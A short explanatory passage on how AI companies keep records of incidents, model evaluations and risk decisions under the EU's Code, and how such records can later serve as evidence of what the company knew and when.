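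The company should also keep these records for years, because lawsuits can start long after a product's release. Signatories to the EU's Code must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years, and documents about their models' evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. It helps to start early because, according to the Code, information that could explain an incident is often scattered, and the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident.

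Good records can also hurt the company that keeps them. If a reviewer read the database entry on 31 March, understood the danger and did nothing, the log would be evidence that the company had actual knowledge on 31 March instead of 15 June.
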